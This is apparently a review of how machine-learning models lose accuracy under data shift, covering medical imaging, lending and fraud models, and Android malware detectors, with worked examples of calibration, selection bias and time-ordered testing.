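AUC measures discrimination, a model's ability to rank cases. Developers usually choose an alarm threshold on their own data. If that threshold stays fixed, a small drop in AUC can come with a large rise in errors, as it did for the Android malware detector trained on apps from 2012.

Suleman and colleagues describe a network that detects neck fractures on CT scans. Its sensitivity was 85% in the original test and 86% in a group of older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 patients without a fracture. If 5% of scanned patients were to have a fracture, the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 43% to 13%.

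The study of the fracture detector was small, with 50 patients who had a fracture and 50 who didn't. Suleman and colleagues rate it at high risk of bias because the researchers selected patients by whether they had a fracture, instead of taking them as they arrived. If the 70% comes from the 50 patients without a fracture, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. That is well below 94%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in anatomy or differences in scan quality may have caused the false alarms.

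The table compares this result with others at fixed thresholds. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* describes a network that finds lesions in images from a swallowed camera. The breast-mass figures are calculated from counts that Moffett and colleagues report, at thresholds chosen so that each network missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke.

| Model | Sensitivity, original data | Sensitivity, new data | Specificity, original data | Specificity, new data |
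|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck fractures, CT | 85% | 86% | 94% | 70% |
| Lesions, swallowed camera | 97% | 90% | 99% | 76% |
| Breast masses, IAIA-BL | 83% | 96% | 57% | 14% |
| Breast masses, ProtoPNet | 81% | 81% | 81% | 46% |
| Breast masses, VGG-16 | 81% | 96% | 83% | 43% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 96% | 95% | 68% | 67% |

VGG-16's AUC was only 0.08 lower at Emory than at Duke, but the share of benign masses it flagged rose from 17% to 57%. The smaller share of cancers at Emory can't explain this rise, because both percentages are of benign masses only. Sensitivity also rose, so the network apparently gave higher scores to both benign and malignant masses. A higher threshold at Emory would have removed many of the false alarms but missed some of the extra cancers.

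The fracture detector, by contrast, must have become worse at separating patients with fractures from patients without them, which no new threshold can fully repair. If all its scores had simply moved up, it would have caught more fractures as well as raising more false alarms, but its sensitivity barely changed. Suleman and colleagues do not report its AUC on the older patients. If the scores of patients with and without fractures follow bell curves of equal width, the sensitivities and specificities imply that the AUC fell from about 0.97 to 0.87.

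Suleman and colleagues' table gives little support to their conclusion that specificity falls more than sensitivity at new hospitals. Four of the six studies report specificity in both settings. It fell by 24 points for the fracture detector and by one point for the prostate model, and it rose in the other two. Which measure falls depends on whether the new images raise or lower the model's scores, and there is no general reason to expect either.

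### Models that transferred well

The prostate model in the last row of the table, which already had European regulatory approval, kept almost exactly the same sensitivity and specificity on outside data, but its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. A model that classifies bone lesions on CT scans went from 92.3% accuracy to 91.1%, although its balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, fell from 86.8% to 83.4%. A third model, which distinguishes Covid-19 from influenza and from healthy lungs on chest CT, went from an AUC of 0.91 to 0.90.

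According to Suleman and colleagues, the prostate and bone models had both been trained on scans from several centers. This fits the argument that training on data from many hospitals keeps a model from relying on the practices of one. But the centers in those studies had also harmonized their scanning protocols, so the new scans probably differed less from the old ones than scans from an arbitrary hospital would have. Either fact could explain the small losses. The prostate model's stable threshold is more impressive than its drop of 0.04 in AUC, which is not much smaller than the average drop of 0.05 for the prostate models trained on one manufacturer or protocol, though the two studies set different tasks.

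Suleman and colleagues also cite a direct comparison on 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions. Models trained on data from all five did better on external data than models trained on data from only one. The multi-institution models presumably had more images as well as more varied ones. Variety may have mattered more, given the earlier argument about narrow training sets, but this comparison alone does not prove it.

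The type of input matters too. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists results for models that detect Parkinson's disease from many kinds of data:

- **Brain scans.** One model, trained on a public research dataset, went from 96.4% accuracy to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India.
- **Brain waves.** Three models that read electrical activity from the scalp changed from 99.7% to 99.9%, from 92.5% to 90.2% and from 99.4% to 95.3%.
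- **Voice.** One model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from groups left out of training, and another's from 0.89 to between 0.77 and 0.82.
- **Movement and handwriting.** When researchers left one language out of training and tested on it, balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%. Guessing would give 50%.

The speech and handwriting models may have done worst because speech and handwriting differ between languages in ways unrelated to the disease. The near-perfect scores on brain waves may be inflated by leakage, which Yu and colleagues warn about.

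A model can also keep its discrimination while its predicted probabilities become inaccurate. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review on an eye cancer, describes three externally tested models, of which one lost 0.005 in AUC and two gained. One of the two that gained, a clinical prediction model, went from an AUC of 0.849 to 0.861 on 240 outside patients, but its calibration was poor for those patients. The review attributes the poor calibration to differences between the populations.

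### Which patients bear the loss

An average can hide a drop in performance that falls almost entirely on one group. The fracture detector's false alarms affected older patients, and the voice and handwriting models failed people who spoke or wrote languages missing from the training data.

Chest X-rays carry a less visible risk because networks can infer a patient's race from them. Suleman and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues, who found that models relying less on such demographic cues kept more of their accuracy in new settings and were fairer across different test populations. Earlier research found that some chest X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients.

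An invented example shows how a demographic shortcut can do this. Suppose that in the training hospital 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and that 70% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones in both groups show a shadow on the X-ray. A model that combines shadow and group by Bayes' theorem gives the following risks to patients with the shadow:

| | Model's prediction | Actual risk, training hospital | Actual risk, new hospital |
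|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with shadow | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Group B, with shadow | 21% | 21% | 37% |

At the new hospital, 20% of each group have the disease, so the shadow indicates the same risk in both groups. With an alarm threshold of 30%, the model finds 70% of the sick patients in group A and none of those in group B. It would also miss the sick patients in group B at the training hospital, but its low predictions would be accurate there. A model without the group as an input would give everyone with the shadow the same risk. The group is easy to leave out of a patient's record, but a network that reads X-rays can infer it from the image.

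A small external test cannot detect such a difference. Half of the Emory images came from Black patients, but only 27 images in total showed malignant masses, so comparing missed cancers between races would have been close to meaningless.

### The same hospital in later years

Models can lose accuracy over time even at the hospital where they were developed, but researchers rarely check for this. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* counted 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, of which 21 had some form of external validation and none had a separate test on data from a later period.

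Drift can occur within a hospital when staff change which tests they order. If doctors order a certain blood test only when a patient worries them, a missing result suggests that the patient is doing fairly well, and a model can use this. If the hospital starts giving the test to everyone on admission, a missing result may just mean that the laboratory is slow. Kopanitsa cites research in which changes like these affected predictions of patients' deterioration even when the mix of patients stayed about the same. The performance of an older statistical score for predicting deaths in intensive care also changed over time.

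Kopanitsa followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. System A predicts whether a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours, and B predicts sepsis. C helps outpatient specialists make a diagnosis from laboratory results, and D predicts bad outcomes from CT and MRI scans. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during the study.

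| System | AUC, validation | AUC, first six months | AUC, later | Calibration slope, validation | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope comes from fitting the outcomes to the model's own predictions:

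$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{observed risk}) = a + b\cdot\operatorname{logit}(\text{predicted risk})$$

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A well-calibrated model has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For system A in the later period, b was 0.71 and a was −0.36. If both numbers come from the same fit, the actual risk was about 65% for patients with a predicted risk of 80%, and about 8% for those with a predicted risk of 5%.

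In the first six months, system A's AUC fell by only 0.01, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. Someone monitoring only AUC could easily have dismissed the change. System B followed the same pattern. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier than discrimination across the systems, but system D does not fit that claim well. Its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four, while the confidence interval for its early calibration slope still included 1.

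Kopanitsa also found that calibration worsened most clearly when more input values were missing or arrived late. In system A, the standardized association with the calibration slope was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for changes in patient demographics, and the confidence interval for demographics included zero. These are correlations, and if the analysis used monthly figures, each system contributed only about two dozen data points. The study also has only one author, from one organization. The systems are anonymous, and it is unclear from their clinical tasks which of them, if any, were deep networks.

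Covid-19 changed both the patients and the way hospitals worked. An independent study evaluated another Epic product, a score that warns of deterioration, on patients admitted with the disease. Kopanitsa cites it as further evidence that good validation results do not guarantee good performance in use.

A deployed model can also change the outcomes used to judge it. If system A correctly warns that a patient is getting worse, staff may treat the patient early and avoid a transfer to intensive care. The record then counts the warning as a false alarm. Kopanitsa raises this problem in general terms. Successful warnings would make high predictions look too high, which would lower both the slope and the intercept. Both fell most in A and B, the two systems that prompt staff to act on patients who may be deteriorating. Some of the apparent loss of calibration may therefore come from patients whom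 the warnings helped, but the outcome records alone cannot show how many.

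## What happens when lending and fraud models meet a changed economy and new customers?

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and even then it has to wait months or years, which makes shift in its data harder to detect. A hospital, by contrast, usually finds out what happened to a patient whether or not its model raised an alarm. Shift is also more likely in financial data because borrowers and fraudsters may change their behavior once they notice what the lender's model rewards.

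### Applicants who never got a loan

Suppose 2,000 people apply to a lender, and half of them have missed a payment. A loan officer accepts everyone with a clean record. She accepts the others only if they have a steady job, which she asks about in an interview but doesn't write down.

| Applicants | Number | Accepted | Default rate if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
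| Missed payment, steady job | 200 | 200 | 10% |
| Missed payment, no steady job | 800 | 0 | 40% |

The lender then trains a model on the 1,200 loans, with the missed payment as its only input. Both kinds of borrower defaulted at a rate of 10%, so the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone. It would appear perfectly calibrated on held-out loans. If the lender replaces the officer with the model and accepts anyone whose predicted risk is below 15%, it will make all 2,000 loans and expect 200 defaults. There will be 440 defaults, including 320 from people the officer would have turned away.

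For this model, the move from accepted borrowers to all applicants is concept shift. Among people with a missed payment, the default rate is 10% for accepted borrowers and 34% for all applicants, because the loan officer also considered whether they had a steady job, which is not an input to the model. If it were, only the mix of applicants would change, which is covariate shift. That is easier to handle in principle, but the lender would still have no data on people with a missed payment and no steady job, so the model would have to extrapolate.

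Some lenders estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. These estimates depend on assumptions that lenders can't check from accepted loans alone. Lending to a random sample of the people the lender would normally reject is more reliable, but it costs money. In the example, 100 such loans would reveal the problem, but about 40 of them would default.

Selection also changes whenever a lender changes its policy, even if the economy and the applicants stay the same. The size of a change in the mix of customers is a poor guide to the harm it does. In *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, Forrest and Djurovic (2025) construct a small example with a scorecard, a model that adds up points for a borrower's characteristics. In it, a large change in the population barely affects the refitted coefficients, while a much smaller change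 in the data alters them greatly.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Lenders often count a loan as a default if the borrower falls at least 90 days behind within 12 months. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, point out that even a model trained on the newest usable loans is therefore based on 12-month-old data when it is first used. The newest peer-to-peer loans in their data date from December 2018, and the outcomes were complete in December 2019. A model trained on those loans and put to use in early 2020 would have included no loans made in 2019 in its training data, and would have been in use for only weeks when the pandemic hit.

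The delay gives every kind of shift time to build up. The lender then has to wait another 12 months for the full results of the model's first decisions.

The further ahead a model predicts default, the longer the gap it needs between training and test data. *Credit Scores* (2024) combines a deep network with boosted trees to predict whether US consumers will default within eight quarters. It leaves an eight-quarter gap because some training labels would otherwise depend on events in the test period. A study without this gap tests a model trained on more recent data than any lender could have used at the time.

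A lender can shorten the wait for labels by predicting something that happens sooner. One dataset that Amed and colleagues use, on two-wheeler loans in India, labels a borrower as bad if they are 30 days late within three months. However, a borrower who is late with an early payment will not necessarily default.

### One bank's borrowers or a whole country's

A bank can train a credit model on its own loans or, if it has access, on loans from many banks. Its own loans resemble the ones it will make next year, while the larger set is more varied. In *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, a working paper from the Central Bank of Brazil, Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026) compared the two choices on loans to very small and small businesses. They used about 200,000 loans a month from 425 institutions in the central bank's credit register.

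For every March and September from 2014 to 2017, Yoshida and colleagues fitted one model to the whole financial system and six narrower ones, one for each of the five largest banks and one for all other institutions combined. All were LASSO models, linear regressions that shrink coefficients and set some to zero, with 114 candidate variables. They scored each model by the correlation between its predictions and actual defaults, which gave 48 comparisons between a narrow model and the system-wide one.

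| Loans used for the comparison | Narrow model better |
|---|---|
| The loans used for training | 46 of 48 |
| Held-out loans from the same month | 42 of 48 |
| Loans from 12 months later | 26 of 48 |

The narrow models did better on held-out loans in almost nine out of ten cases, but a year later they did better in little more than half. In 30 of the 48 cases, a bank that chose whichever model did better on held-out loans would have picked the one that also did better a year later.

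Overfitting was a cause as well as shift. Two of the models for one bank, called Bank C, had a correlation more than 40% lower on held-out loans than on their training loans, even though both sets came from the same month. The narrow models for Banks B and E lost only one of 16 later comparisons, while those for Banks C and D lost 13 of 16, though most of the differences were small.

The system-wide model did not consistently perform best either, although its training data were far more varied. Varied data may protect a model against a change in the bank's customers, but they also dilute patterns specific to that bank. The balance between these effects evidently differed from bank to bank.

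Yoshida and colleagues also looked for a way to choose between the two models before any repayment outcomes arrive. Their most successful method averages the models' predictions for each current loan and treats that average as the true probability of default. It then simulates defaults 1,000 times and picks the model whose predictions correlate better with the simulated defaults in most of the simulations. The method assumes that the truth lies halfway between the models, which may be wrong. It picked the model that later performed better in 34 of 48 cases, compared with 30 when the choice was based on held-out loans. That difference could be luck, because the same six groups of lenders recur and the 48 cases are therefore not independent.

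### Lending through the pandemic

*A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* reports a sudden loss of accuracy in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The drop affected every model it compares, from a linear model to boosted trees that also account for where and when defaults cluster. Their AUCs rose again in the following years, which suggests a temporary concept shift that none of the models could have learned from earlier data.

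Rau and Shuaib (2022), in *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, compared machine learning methods on peer-to-peer loans from 2017 to 2021. Defaults on short loans were considerably harder to predict than defaults on long ones, especially during the pandemic. A loan application cannot show a sudden future loss of earnings, and Rau and Shuaib argue that borrowers with short loans have less room to absorb one because repayments take up more of their income.

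In that study, total borrowing and the age of the account were the most important predictors both before and during the pandemic. Inputs can keep their order of importance even when together they explain less, so a bank that checked only which inputs mattered most could have concluded that little had changed.

Banks also forecast the default rate of a whole portfolio from unemployment and economic growth. During the pandemic, governments and central banks supported borrowers on a large scale, so people who lost their jobs could often keep up their payments. *Modeling credit risk in the presence of central bank and government intervention*, by Engelmann, reports that these forecasts were highly inaccurate in 2020 and 2021 because the support distorted the old relation between the economy and defaults. Engelmann argues that no adjustment to the usual time-series models can fix this, and proposes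 explicitly including government intervention in the model. That would help in the next crisis only if the bank can guess what the government will do.

### Random and time-based tests

Researchers comparing models for tabular data, such as loan records, long paid little attention to dates. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and judged that 53 might drift over time. Only 15 had the timestamps needed to test a model on later records.

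Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight timestamped datasets from industry. One contains loans from the lender Home Credit, and the others cover insurance sales, shopping offers, house prices, food preparation and delivery times, driving times and weather. To isolate the effect of splitting the data by time, they tested four kinds of model on three time-based splits and three random splits of the same size, with 15 random seeds each.

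The way the data was split into training and test records changed which models looked best. On six of the eight datasets, boosted trees had a smaller lead over neural networks when the test records came later than the training records. A network called TabR, which looks up similar training records before it makes a prediction, did better with random splits, where it beat a plain network on two datasets and boosted trees on a third.

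Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may cope less well with drift, or that random splits let them exploit a leak. A random split puts other records from the same week as each test record in the training set, so a model can learn that week's conditions. Scores also varied more between random seeds on the time-based tests, as D'Amour and colleagues found for other kinds of shift.

On later Home Credit loans, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.857 for the best single neural network and 0.817 for a linear model. The lead of boosted trees shrank on six datasets, but the loan dataset was not one of them, so this comparison gives little reason to think boosted trees are a poor choice for lending.

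Home Credit is also a case where a model appeared to improve with age. Its error rate fell during the test period even though the data were shifting. Rubachev and colleagues explain that outcomes can become less noisy over time, and so easier to predict. In that case, a model trained on loans from the later period would have done even better.

A simpler explanation is that defaults may have become rarer. If the default rate falls from 3% to 2%, the error rate of a model that predicts repayment for everyone also falls from 3% to 2%, even though the model hasn't learned anything.

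*Calibrated Credit Intelligence* (Nayak, 2026) reports the opposite trend in data from the same competition. Nayak was testing his own method, but he also gives results for a standard boosted-tree model, whose area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.426 in an earlier period to 0.392 in a later one. This measure averages the share of alarms that are correct over all alarm thresholds, so, unlike AUC, it tends to fall when defaults become rarer. A lower default rate could therefore produce both the decline in Nayak's results and the improvement that Rubachev and colleagues saw. A lender can't tell from either result alone whether the model got worse at ranking borrowers.

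*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) examines how developers should divide the older records in the TabReD datasets between training and validation. Developers use the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If they always reserve the newest records before the test period for validation, the model never trains on the data most like those it will meet. The paper compares a random division with a new time-based one. The two performed about equally well, but results with the random division depended heavily on the particular split and the random seed. A model's apparent weakness under drift can therefore come partly from how its developer used dates to divide the records.

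### Do complex models age faster than scorecards?

Many people in banking expect a flexible model to outperform a scorecard at first and then deteriorate faster, because it has learned more details that will not last. Amed and colleagues tested this directly with four kinds of model. The table shows each model's AUC first on held-out loans from the training period and then on later loans.

| Model | Peer-to-peer loans, US | Small-business loans, US | Two-wheeler loans, India |
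|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.702 → 0.682 | 0.757 → 0.748 | 0.700 → 0.664 |
| Random forest | 0.701 → 0.678 | 0.879 → 0.882 | 0.725 → 0.687 |
| Boosted trees | 0.705 → 0.687 | 0.924 → 0.936 | 0.684 → 0.650 |
| Neural network | 0.694 → 0.655 | 0.796 → 0.785 | 0.731 → 0.681 |

The neural network's performance fell the most on all three datasets, which supports the expectation. The evidence is strongest for the peer-to-peer loans, where its performance fell about twice as much as any other model's on a later sample of 99,120 loans. For the small-business loans, its performance fell by only 0.002 more than logistic regression's, and the later sample contained only about 275 defaults, so that difference is not meaningful.

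Contrary to the expectation, boosted trees lost slightly less AUC than logistic regression on two of the datasets and gained AUC on the third, even though they are much more flexible. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost about as much as logistic regression on two datasets and gained slightly on the third.

A lender should also care more about how well a model performs on later loans than about how much its performance has dropped. The neural network's performance dropped more than logistic regression's, but it was still better on later loans in two of the three datasets.

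Other studies mostly find that complex models keep their lead. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* proposes a model that treats each borrower's credit history as a curve over time. Its AUC on later borrowers was 0.008 higher than that of logistic regression, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and 0.005 higher than that of boosted trees, a difference that could be due to chance. *Predicting Consumer Default* is a stronger counterexample, because its deep model stayed as good at ranking borrowers through a recession and the conventional credit score did not.

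*DefaultGNN* (2026) predicts which companies will default from the network of payments between buyers and sellers. Its deep model, trained on data from 2018, lost little performance through 2023, while boosted trees and a simpler graph network lost much more. However, the developers were testing their own model, and this comparison did not include a scorecard.

Models may still rank borrowers well when the economy changes, partly because default is so persistent. In the data behind *Credit Scores*, a consumer in default had an 85% chance of being in default in the next period, compared with 13% for a consumer who was not. Any model with data on who is already in default will therefore rank people fairly well in almost any year, but this doesn't help it assess new loans to people with clean records.

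Some tests are too short to show how models age. *Deep Learning in Credit Risk Assessment* (2026) used loans that an Indian non-bank lender made between May and August 2025. The deep network was better calibrated than logistic regression and was moderately better than boosted trees, but four months of loans could hardly show which model would keep performing well the longest.

On this evidence, a lender has no general reason to expect a scorecard to stay accurate longer than boosted trees. Ordinary neural networks may be more fragile, but the evidence for this comes largely from one study.

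Very little of the evidence comes from models that lenders were using. The part of the test that Amed and colleagues call "production" is a simulation on past loans. In it, boosted trees without updates had an AUC of 0.679 on peer-to-peer loans by the twelfth month and 0.889 on small-business loans by the twelfth quarter. The figures for the two-wheeler loans contradict each other. Yoshida and colleagues used real loans from Brazilian banks but built the models themselves. The Bank of England's 2020 survey of UK banks is closer to practice, although the banks assessed their own systems.

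Simulations on past loans also include only borrowers whom the old process approved, so they miss the effect of approving different people. In the loan officer example, such a test would contain none of the 800 people whose loans caused most of the unexpected defaults. A complex model that approves different people from the old scorecard could fail in this way even if it ranked past borrowers well.

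### Borrowers, fraudsters and traders who respond

A model can also cause the concept shift that later makes it less accurate. If people learn that a credit score rewards a low card balance on the day the bank reports it, some will pay off the card just before that day and borrow again just after. Their recorded balance falls while their risk stays the same, so a low balance no longer indicates as low a risk as it did in the training data.

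Fraudsters have more to gain from such adjustments and can make them faster. Suppose a bank sees 100 fraudulent transfers a month to new payees, 80 of them above $1,000 and 20 below. It starts checking every transfer above $1,000 to a new payee and catches 80% of the fraud. The fraudsters notice and soon make 80 of their 100 transfers below the limit, so the bank catches only 20%. If honest customers make 20,000 small transfers a month to new payees, fraud has risen from 0.1% to 0.4% of such transfers.

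Natural change can affect a fraud model differently from fraudsters' adaptation. Before a holiday, honest customers might make twice as many large transfers to new payees. The bank would still catch 80% of the fraud, but its false alarms would double. A bank that counts only alarms would notice this increase but could miss the adaptation, because alarms would fall only slightly when fraudsters changed tactics.

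A rise in missed fraud does not prove that fraudsters are responding to the model, though, because a new telephone scam might happen to involve small sums. The bank could test this by introducing the check in one region first. If fraud moves below $1,000 only there, the check is probably the cause. The comparison can still mislead if fraudsters move their large transfers to the other region.

Fraudsters in past transaction records were responding to the controls in place at the time. Testing a new fraud model on those records can show how it would have handled their changes of method, but not how they would have responded to the new model. The labels also have gaps, because a bank that blocks a transfer outright may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

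In financial markets, trading on a prediction can destroy the relationship it relies on. If a signal reliably showed that a share would rise by 1% tomorrow, traders who knew this would buy it today and push the price up until little of the rise was left. The signal would then predict almost nothing. P(Y|X) is therefore unstable even when the economy is calm, and a model that did well on past prices may fail because other traders have found the same pattern.

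Some market quantities are easier to predict. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) studies credit spreads in China, the extra interest investors demand for lending to a risky company. From 2020 to 2022, machine learning models predicted spreads better than a traditional model based on credit ratings. A spread depends on lasting features of the company, and predicting its level does not by itself offer traders a profit that they could compete away. The study trained its models on a rolling six-month window, so the result shows that models trained on recent data could keep up during the pandemic, but not how long a model would have stayed accurate without retraining.

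## How quickly do malware and intrusion detectors lose accuracy?

A malware detector has to distinguish malicious software from benign software, and both keep changing. Benign apps change as developers adopt new tools and operating systems change their rules. In Android 9, for example, Google withdrew permissions for text messages and call logs that older detectors used as features (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*). *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on networks, where new legitimate behavior keeps appearing while attackers adopt new tools as soon as they can and change tactics because security teams track them.

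Malware changes partly through new families, which are groups of related malicious programs, and partly through new variants of old families. *FARM* (2026), a paper on Windows malware, calls the arrival of new families "label drift", which differs from label shift, a change in how common malware is. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) identified 6,787 families among malicious files from little more than a year. Twelve of them made up about a third of the files, while 3,124 had five files or fewer each. Families also disappear, and only ten of the 1,380 in LAMDA, the set of about a million Android apps described earlier, appear in every year of the data through 2024.

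Some changes in malware are direct responses to detection. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android trojan that hinders analysis by scrambling its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions. Old methods can also return. Sabbah and colleagues report that text-message trojans reappeared after a decline.

### Testing in order of time

By 2018, researchers had published Android malware detectors with F1 scores of up to 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that the way researchers arranged their tests had inflated such scores. They proposed three rules:

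- **Every training app must be older than every test app.** Otherwise a detector can train on one variant of a new family and then recognize the others, which it could not have done when the family first appeared.
- **Benign and malicious apps in a test must come from the same period.** Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by an Android function that did not exist when the malware was written.
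- **The share of malware in the test must be realistic.** Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 19%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%.

Pendlebury and colleagues applied these rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. The detectors they tested included Drebin, a linear model that uses features such as permissions, and MaMaDroid, a random forest that uses the patterns in which an app's functions call one another. In cross-validation, which mixes the years, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

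The third rule matters because F1 depends heavily on how common malware is. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test data, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.96, even on apps newer than those it was trained on. A detector that labeled every app as malware would have had an F1 of 0.95 on that test, since 90% of its alarms would be correct and it would miss no malware.

To compare detectors that age differently, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time, or AUT. It is the area under the curve of a score plotted against time, divided by the length of the period:

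$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{N-1}+\tfrac12 s_N}{N-1}$$

Here N is the number of test periods, usually months, and $s_k$ is the score in month k. The first and last scores count half because each lies at an edge of the area. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60 in its first five months. The top of the fraction is 0.45 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 2.85, and dividing by four gives an AUT of about 0.71. A second detector that scored 0.75 every month would have an AUT of 0.75, so it would be the better choice for five months without an update. But over the first three months, the first detector is better, with an AUT of 0.80. An AUT is therefore only meaningful together with the period it covers. It also doesn't show whether a detector improved or declined, because the same scores in reverse order would give the same AUT.

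Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep network that used the same features as Drebin. A buyer comparing the best scores in the original papers would have chosen MaMaDroid. Drebin did better than the deep network in the first few months and worse later. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

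### Android apps from 2013 to 2025

Haque and colleagues trained their detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps up to January 2025. The table gives the results for boosted trees, averaged over the years in each period and over five runs.

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, held out | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
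| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

The detector got worse because it missed more malware, even though it raised fewer false alarms. Haque and colleagues suggest that benign apps changed less than malicious ones. Another possible reason is that newer apps of both kinds lack the features that used to mark malware, so the detector gives all of them lower scores, which would also explain the drop in false alarms. In that case, lowering the alarm threshold would recover some of the missed malware, but not all of it, because the AUC fell too.

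The neural network in the same comparison had about the same F1 score as boosted trees in the later periods but ranked apps better, with an AUC of 0.83 for 2016–2017 and 0.84 for 2018–2025. The results varied so much between years and runs that this advantage could be due to chance.

Part of the fall in F1 is due to label shift. Haque and colleagues collected more than 20,000 malicious apps for every year up to 2022, but only 7,892 for 2023, 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025. They kept more than 44,000 benign apps for each of those three years. If a detector caught all 23 malicious apps from 2025 and flagged 1.3% of the benign ones, it would raise 580 false alarms and have an F1 score of about 0.07. That score would lower the 2018–2025 average even though the detector classified almost every app correctly. The share of malware missed does not depend on the ratio of malicious to benign apps, so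 it is better evidence of decline, although the 2025 figure is based on only 23 malicious apps.

The F1 scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, rose again for apps from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. On the older API Graph data, boosted trees trained on apps from 2012 scored 0.86 on apps from 2013, 0.67 on apps from 2014 and 0.68 on apps from 2015 to 2018, so most of the loss came early. No single yearly rate of decay would describe both datasets.

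Some families contributed more to the change than others. For the ten long-lived families, Haque and colleagues measured how many features each year's samples shared with the next year's. Families such as airpush, plankton and smsreg changed little, while umpay, fakeapp and dnotua changed much more around 2017 and 2018, when the detectors also performed poorly. But these families cannot explain the whole decline, since roughly 40% of the malicious apps in LAMDA belong to no identified family. According to Sabbah and colleagues' summary, Chow and others attribute falling performance mainly to the arrival of new families and changes in some existing ones.

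### Which inputs and models last longest?

Sabbah and colleagues compared static and dynamic features on KronoDroid, a dataset of about 78,000 Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Static features, such as the permissions an app requests, come from reading its files. Dynamic features come from running the app and counting its requests to the operating system. Dynamic features became unreliable faster, even though an app's behavior might seem harder to disguise. Models trained on apps from 2008 to 2014 had an accuracy on later apps of 0.95 with static features and 0.76 with dynamic ones. When the years were mixed, a random forest had an accuracy of 0.98 with static features and 0.94 with dynamic ones, so most of the gap appeared only when models were tested on later apps.

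The choice of algorithm made much less difference. Random forests, boosted trees and several kinds of neural network all lost accuracy in similar ways. Sabbah and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might have revealed larger differences between the algorithms.

Models lost far more accuracy over time at identifying a malicious app's family than at detecting that the app was malicious. When the training and test data both mixed apps from different years, a random forest using static features assigned 94% of apps to the correct one of ten families. Sabbah and colleagues report that models trained on malware from 2008 to 2012 and tested on later years were 37% accurate with static features and 47% accurate with both kinds of features combined. A detector can flag a changed variant as malicious without identifying its family.

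One of their models had apparently learned little to begin with, so its low accuracy on balanced data is probably not the severe drift it looks like. This boosted-tree model used the sequence of an app's function calls, and on a second dataset, Troid, it had an accuracy of 0.96 on apps from 2023. Only 32 of those 939 apps were malicious, so a model that called every app benign would have scored 0.97. After the researchers balanced the two classes in each year, the boosted-tree model's accuracy was 0.55.

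Sabbah and colleagues also tested whether language models lose less accuracy over time, using Llama 3.3 from Meta and Exaone 3.5 from LG. They used few-shot learning, in which a model gets a few labeled examples in its prompt and no further training. Each prompt contained 30 labeled apps from one year and a new app from another, each reduced to 30 numbers. On data from an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, Exaone had a median F1 score of nearly 1.00. Both models still did worse in some years.

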